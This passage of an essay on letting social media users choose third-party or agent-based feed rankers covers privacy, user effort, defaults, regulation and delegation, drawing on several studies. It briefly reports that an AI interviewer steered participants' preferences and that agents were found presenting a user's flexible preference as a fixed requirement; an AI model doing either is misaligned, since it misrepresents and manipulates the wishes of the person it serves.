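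Sending only limited fields is enough for simple preferences. If Facebook sends only the label "health", the ranker can move all health posts up or down. But it can't distinguish Ben's news from a cousin's false claim about vaccines, and it depends on Facebook's labels, so the ranking still partly reflects the platform's judgment. The label may also reveal too much, since a series of "health" posts from one person suggests an illness.

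Processing on the device protects Ben best, provided the phone's operating system stops the ranking software from sending his post anywhere. Its main weakness is that a phone can't run the largest models. A ranker could avoid much of this problem by scoring public posts on a server and restricted ones on the phone. This would also keep most of the savings from reusing scores, because those come mostly from public posts that appear in many feeds, and only Ben's 150 friends can see his post.

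A law would have to specify these safeguards instead of leaving them to the platform. In 2020, Facebook threatened to block a browser extension that New York University researchers used to collect political ads from consenting users, arguing that the extension could also see posts by those users' friends. If Facebook could decide for itself what counts as adequate protection for Ben, it could block Ana's ranker for the same reason.

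## How much work falls on the user

Suppose a law lets Ana, who wants less contempt and more local news in her feed, replace Facebook's ranking with one of her choice. She still has to choose a supplier, tell the new ranker what she wants, pay for it, and notice when it goes wrong. These four tasks make up the alignment burden, the work of getting a system to serve the person it acts for. Platforms ask users to do almost none of this work, which is a large part of their appeal.

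| Task | Platform's default | Third-party ranker | Personal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say what you want | Scroll and click; the platform infers the rest | Pick a feed, set weights or write instructions | Answer questions and correct mistakes |
| Choose a provider | Nothing to do | Compare many small ones | Compare a few large ones, or set up your own |
| Notice failure | Spot unwanted posts, but not missing ones | The same, and watch for a feed that breaks or changes hands | Check what the agent did as well as what it showed |
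| Bear the cost | Ads, tracking and regretted time | Setup, upkeep and perhaps a fee | A fee or ads, and mistakes with real money |

### Clicks and considered wishes

Clicking takes Ana no extra effort, and it shows what she picks, which may differ from what she would admit to wanting. But she picks quickly, so her clicks may not match what she would endorse on reflection. She may open every taunt in a political argument and wish an hour later that she had read about the new bus routes instead.

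People also click and follow for reasons other than wanting more of the same. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool that builds Bluesky feeds from written instructions. Some participants said they followed certain colleagues out of professional obligation. Another complained that lingering on one post could fill a feed with similar ones, even if the post hadn't been very interesting.

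People can find it hard or uncomfortable to say what they want. One Bonsai participant struggled to describe their sense of humor. Another wanted to see less of a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write that down when the people living through it couldn't ignore it.

Users' wishes also change. Liu and colleagues point out that the same person may want strict filtering during a stressful period and more variety at other times. If Ana asks for no politics on Monday and opens three political stories on Friday, her data can't show whether she changed her mind or gave in to temptation. A ranker has to give priority to either her request or her later clicks, and better technology won't settle which it should choose.

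### Tools that ask users what they want

A good interviewer can help people describe the feed they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 400 Americans who regularly used X. Each participant first wrote a description of a feed they would like. Half then answered an AI interviewer's questions about the feed's purpose, topics and qualities such as tone, and rated how much each preference mattered. The other half wrote a second description on their own, with written guidance on the same points.

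A language model turned each participant's two descriptions into two feeds, drawing on 10,000 to 20,000 Bluesky posts. Participants then rated the top 20 posts in each feed and said which feed they preferred.

| | After the interview | After written guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the second feed | 48% | 33% |
| No preference | 23% | 37% |
| Preferred the first feed | 29% | 28% |

After the interview, people liked 56% of the posts in the resulting feed, up from 50% in their first feed, and disliked 22%, down from 28%. Written guidance made no significant difference. One sports fan had asked for scores and trade rumors and got a first feed that was mostly soccer. The interviewer asked which leagues mattered, and the second feed covered American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts.

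The interview took longer than writing alone, but participants found it no more mentally demanding and slightly less frustrating.

Still, more than a quarter preferred the feed they had described without help. Some found the new one repetitive. Others got irrelevant posts, which can happen when a long list of requirements leaves too few posts to show. Suppose 100 posts in a pool of 10,000 are about *Star Wars*. If a fan adds four more requirements that each rule out half of the remaining posts, only about six are left to fill 20 places. Popowski and colleagues suggest searching a larger pool or warning users when they have asked for too much.

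The interviewer also seems to have shaped the preferences it recorded. Participants often adopted its suggestions, sometimes by copying and pasting them. Interviewed participants rated their first feeds lower than the other group did, perhaps because the questions had made them more demanding. A librarian's good questions can influence a reader in a similar way, but a company that sells advertising could abuse that influence through its interviewer. The study measured satisfaction in a single session, so it doesn't show whether people would still like their feeds a month later.

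The Bonsai study lasted longer but was much smaller. Its 15 participants used the tool for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds. They described what they wanted, and a language model proposed sources and a list of things to include or limit, which they could edit. The model then scored each post from 0 to 10 against the list, and participants chose how much relevance, recency and popularity should count.

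Getting started with Bonsai was quick. One participant who had used other feed builders a lot estimated that a feed that took five minutes in Bonsai would otherwise have taken hours. Only four people kept refining their feeds, and they thought it was worthwhile. Five made few changes because the first version was good enough. The other six were disappointed with their first feed and either stopped using it or built a different one.

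Several people wanted a feed that followed their instructions but also learned from their behavior. As one put it, "I'm very lazy and I want to be more in control." A ranker could do both by using Ana's clicks only to choose among the posts her instructions allow. It would never show her the contemptuous posts she had ruled out, however often she clicked on such posts, but it could learn that she reads about schools and skips the football results.

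A personal agent that already has Ana's calendar and shopping data could ask her fewer questions. But its mistakes about what she wants would affect more than her feed, and researchers have found agents presenting a user's flexible preference as a fixed requirement.

### Choosing, and failing to choose

A user gets Facebook's ranking without choosing anything. On Bluesky, she would have tens of thousands of custom feeds to choose from, nearly half of them with no likes. She would have fewer personal agents to compare, but it is hard to judge from outside whether their makers are loyal to the user.

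Since 2023, the Digital Services Act (DSA) has required the largest platforms in Europe to offer a simpler choice, a feed that isn't based on profiling. Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for how many people use it. The Next Web's *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* calls adoption "modest" without giving a number. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that the European Commission invited bids in August 2025 for research on, among other things, how often users switch.

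Low use could mean that people like the default or can't find the alternative. The DSA Observatory's *Investigation* found limited access to unprofiled feeds on Facebook, TikTok and Snapchat. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, complained in March 2026 that YouTube offers no real alternative to users who switch off profiling.

The Dutch case against Meta shows how much an app's design affects the work left to users. An Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop switching people back to the profiled feed, finding that making users choose "again and again" led to choice fatigue. Meta changed the apps for Dutch users in January 2026, although about 4% of them didn't get the update until at least mid-March. An appeals court upheld the order that month and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. In the meantime, Dutch users can keep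 a chronological feed of the accounts they follow, according to Bits of Freedom's *Meta implements and appeals court orders*. If Meta published how many people use that feed in the Netherlands and in neighboring Belgium, the comparison would help show whether people who don't use it dislike it or just find it hard to keep.

Cookie banners provide better evidence about defaults. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) had American volunteers install a browser extension that showed them randomly varied banners and carried out their choices. With a neutral banner, 61% accepted all cookies during ordinary browsing. Hiding the "reject" button behind an extra click cut rejections by 9.4%, while changing colors or the order of the buttons had little effect.

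The second most common response, after accepting everything, was to close the banner without choosing. About 52% of participants thought this meant rejecting cookies, although most American sites treat it as acceptance. An earlier field study, *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), estimated that if sites followed the EU's principle of data protection by default, fewer than 0.1% of users would actively agree to third-party cookies. The two studies differ in country and method, but the gap between 61% and 0.1% is a reason not to treat take-up as a measure of what people want.

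The same arithmetic applies to rankers:

share using the default = share who choose it + share who choose nothing

If 6% of users picked an outside ranker, 14% picked Facebook's and 80% closed the choice screen without choosing, Facebook's ranking would have 94% of users as the default, but 14% if an outside ranker were the default. So a choice screen that people can close still lets whoever sets the default decide for most users.

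Australia plans to require social media companies to notify new and existing users and ask whether they want personalized recommendations in their default feed, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Australia introduces digital safety bill* (2026) reported the bill's introduction in October. Pearlman (2026), in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*, reported that most experts would have preferred a law under which algorithmic feeds weren't the default. If users dismiss the notification without reading it, as they might a cookie banner, the feed they get as a result will matter more than the wording of the question.

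Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, objected that turning off its recommendations can cut engagement by up to 50% and sharply lowers satisfaction, because brands and publishers fill a chronological feed. Lower engagement doesn't show that users are worse off, and reducing it is arguably the point of the bill. Meta's 2020 experiments also found smaller drops in time spent, 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, according to El Malki and colleagues. But Mosseri's complaint about brands is reasonable, and a chronological feed is still very different from the local news Ana wants.

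### What a filter leaves out

Ana can see when a filter shows her something she dislikes, but not when it hides something she would have liked. Suppose she would want 30 out of 1,000 posts, and the filter shows her 20 posts, including 15 of those 30. She sees five bad posts and thinks the filter works fairly well, but it has hidden half of what she wanted. She would have to read about 60 hidden posts at random to find one of the 15 she missed.

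Even researchers tend to check only the posts that a tool shows. Seven people rated posts from 14 Bonsai feeds and judged 70% of them relevant, but they couldn't tell from those posts what Bonsai had wrongly left out. One participant asked to see how many posts the tool had found and how many it had dropped at each stage.

A ranker could show Ana a few rejected posts each week. Posts that just missed the cutoff would show her whether the cutoff was too strict. A random sample would also catch posts that the ranker had scored far too low, but she would have to read more posts.

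Ana also can't tell when Facebook's own feed leaves out posts she would have valued. Facebook can survey thousands of users to look for such errors, but it has more reason to look for lost engagement than for posts that people would have valued. A small company is less able to run surveys. A personal agent could explain its choices, but Ana would be relying on the agent's own account.

Liu and colleagues propose letting users inspect and edit the profile a system holds about them. Each entry would record whether the user stated the preference or the system inferred it, what any inference was based on, and how long the preference should last. If Ana spent a week reading about cancer treatment after a friend fell ill, a hidden profile might treat her as interested in disease for months. With a profile she could edit, she could find and delete that inference.

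If the profile were also portable, Ana could give it to two rankers and look at the posts that only one picked. She would spot omissions much more easily this way than by reading hidden posts at random.

But an inspectable profile shows what a ranker has inferred about Ana without showing whether the ranker uses those inferences. A readable record of her health worries, politics and shopping would also be useful to an insurer or an abusive partner. Liu and colleagues argue that portable profiles need limits on how recipients may use them, and a way for users to withdraw access. They also concede that visible profiles move complexity rather than remove it, since someone now has to read and correct them.

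Instagram's editable list of topics, called Your Algorithm, is a simple version of such a profile. Social Media Today reports that Instagram is extending it from short videos and the Explore page to the main feed.

### Time and money

Written instructions cost more to follow than a fixed menu of values, because the ranker can't reuse its scores for other users. A model has to judge each post against Ana's own instructions, which again costs about $12 a month for 1,000 posts a day. A cheaper program could first pick the 50 most promising posts each day, which would cut the model's cost to 60 cents a month but might discard posts that Ana wanted.

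Time may matter more than money. Suppose Ana spends 20 minutes setting up a feed and ten minutes a month adjusting it, or 140 minutes in the first year. If she reads the feed for half an hour a day, that is about 1.3% of her reading time, so even a modest improvement would make up for it. But she has to put in the effort before she sees any improvement, and there may not be one. One Bonsai participant said they would gain time but would also have to put time in.

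Zhou and colleagues note that people mostly open feeds for entertainment, and that continuous configuration fits poorly with that purpose. Someone might happily spend an hour comparing insurance policies once a year and still resent spending five minutes adjusting a feed after work.

### One bargain for everyone

Platforms employ large teams to tune their feeds and can test each change on millions of people. Critics might understandably call it abandonment to leave that job to each user, working alone on a phone. El Malki and colleagues warn of "user agency theatre", in which companies cite rarely used controls as proof that users are in charge.

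In *What's Missing in the 'Agentic' Story* (2026), Mark Nottingham, who has long worked on internet standards, explains why individual control can fail and argues that web browsers work as a form of collective bargaining. A browser lets a site display pages and run limited code, but doesn't give it free access to the user's computer. Browser makers, websites and others agree on these limits openly in standards bodies, and competing browsers apply them. Every user gets the same protections, including people who know nothing about standards bodies.

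Cookie banners leave each user to deal with each site alone. The site has far more bargaining power, and people give up "out of exhaustion". Nottingham fears that AI agents will repeat this problem. No standard defines what an agent may do or whom it represents, so users could face an endless series of permission requests. Running an agent in a sealed environment wouldn't solve the problem if the agent could keep asking for more access. Websites also worry because they can't predict what an agent will do with their data.

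The cookie experiment supports one part of this argument, that individual bargaining wastes time. Participants spent an average of 7.34 seconds on a neutral banner and visited 53 sites a week. If every site had a banner, that would take about six and a half minutes a week, which Farronato and colleagues value at $4. They estimate that making one choice in the browser would leave each user $3.70 a week better off than even the best site-by-site banners, mostly by saving time. Even people who would choose differently on different sites would gain. The experiment is weaker evidence that bargaining wears people down, because showing banners more often had no significant effect on what they chose.

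A single agreement for all users suits some questions about rankers and agents better than others. Ana and her neighbor probably both want an agent that labels paid recommendations and asks before it spends money. A standard could settle those rules for everyone, but not how much football belongs in a feed, because they want different amounts. Ana should have to say what she likes, but she shouldn't have to negotiate her basic protections.

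Nottingham acknowledges that browsers have failed users too, citing Google's retention of data from Chrome's private browsing mode. The standards process is also slow, and standards for agents are hard to write while people are still working out what agents should do.

### Handing the work to someone else

Ana could subscribe to a ranker from her local library, a newspaper or a parents' group instead of building one herself, and rely on the provider's staff to choose sources and fix mistakes. Zhou and colleagues describe earlier research in which users democratically delegated curation to people or communities they trusted.

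Sharing a feed could save users a lot of time. If a library employee spends ten hours a week on a feed with 10,000 subscribers, that is 3.6 seconds of work per subscriber. If each subscriber spent five minutes a week instead, the total would be more than 800 hours. A capable agent could save users even more time by interviewing them once, learning from their corrections and running its own checks.

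Delegation is a strong reply to the charge of abandonment because it removes most of the work of writing and maintaining instructions. But Ana still has to decide whom to trust, and she may not notice if the library loses its funding or the agent starts to favor advertisers. An outside auditor could check for such changes on behalf of all subscribers, but someone would have to pay for that too. On Bluesky, unpaid volunteers do much of this work for readers.

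A shared curator's mistakes affect everyone who relies on it. If a library's filter hides every post about a school closure, thousands of parents miss the news at once. But thousands of readers are also more likely than one to notice the error, which helps if the library gives them a way to report it and responds to their reports.

### Children and people with little time

The studies provide the least evidence about the people who would find these tools hardest to use. Fourteen of the 15 Bonsai participants were academics, and the elicitation study recruited native English speakers with experience of online research tasks. People with little free time and limited English might find even a friendly interview too demanding.

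In El Malki and colleagues' interviews, people who had used other feed builders were more willing to put in effort, and those who put in more effort generally got better results. If that holds more widely, confident users will move to better feeds and everyone else will stay on the default. The platform might then face less pressure to improve the default feed, because the people most likely to complain would have left it.

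Children are a harder case because nobody would expect a ten-year-old to audit a ranker. A parent could choose one, but parents also have limited time, and their wishes may conflict with the child's interests. A teenager looking for help with an abusive father shouldn't have to depend on a filter the father controls or an agent that sends him alerts. Schools and children's charities could recommend rankers that have passed independent tests, but many children would still get whatever ranker the platform supplies.

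### What platforms could still owe users

Platforms can have duties that apply whatever users choose. The DSA already requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce serious risks from their services. In February 2026, the European Commission provisionally found that TikTok had not properly assessed how features such as autoplay, infinite scroll and highly personalized recommendations could harm users, including minors and vulnerable adults (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). In July, the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Facebook and Instagram.

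In *Digital Services Act keeping us safe online* (2025), the European Commission also presents choice as a protection, telling people that unpersonalized feeds help them avoid addictive content. The advice may be sound, but a platform could use such a feed as an excuse for leaving its default unchanged. Regulators would therefore need to judge the feed most people get by default.

Australia's bill combines the two approaches. It would give users a choice of feed and impose a duty of care, requiring online services to identify foreseeable harms and take reasonable steps against them. Angus, Burgess and Third (2026), in *Australia Wants an Off Switch for 'The Algorithm.' That's the Wrong Fix*, welcome that duty and regret that the off switch has drawn most of the attention. The duty would do more for people who never open their settings, because it requires nothing of them.

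Platforms could also keep the duties that only they can carry out. They control autoplay and notifications, which an outside ranker can't change by reordering posts. They can remove a post for everyone, remember a user's choice across devices and make it as easy to stop using a ranker as to start. If Ana's outside ranker filled her feed with fraudulent investment offers, the ranker's maker should be held responsible for promoting them, but Facebook should still have to remove them and act on her report.
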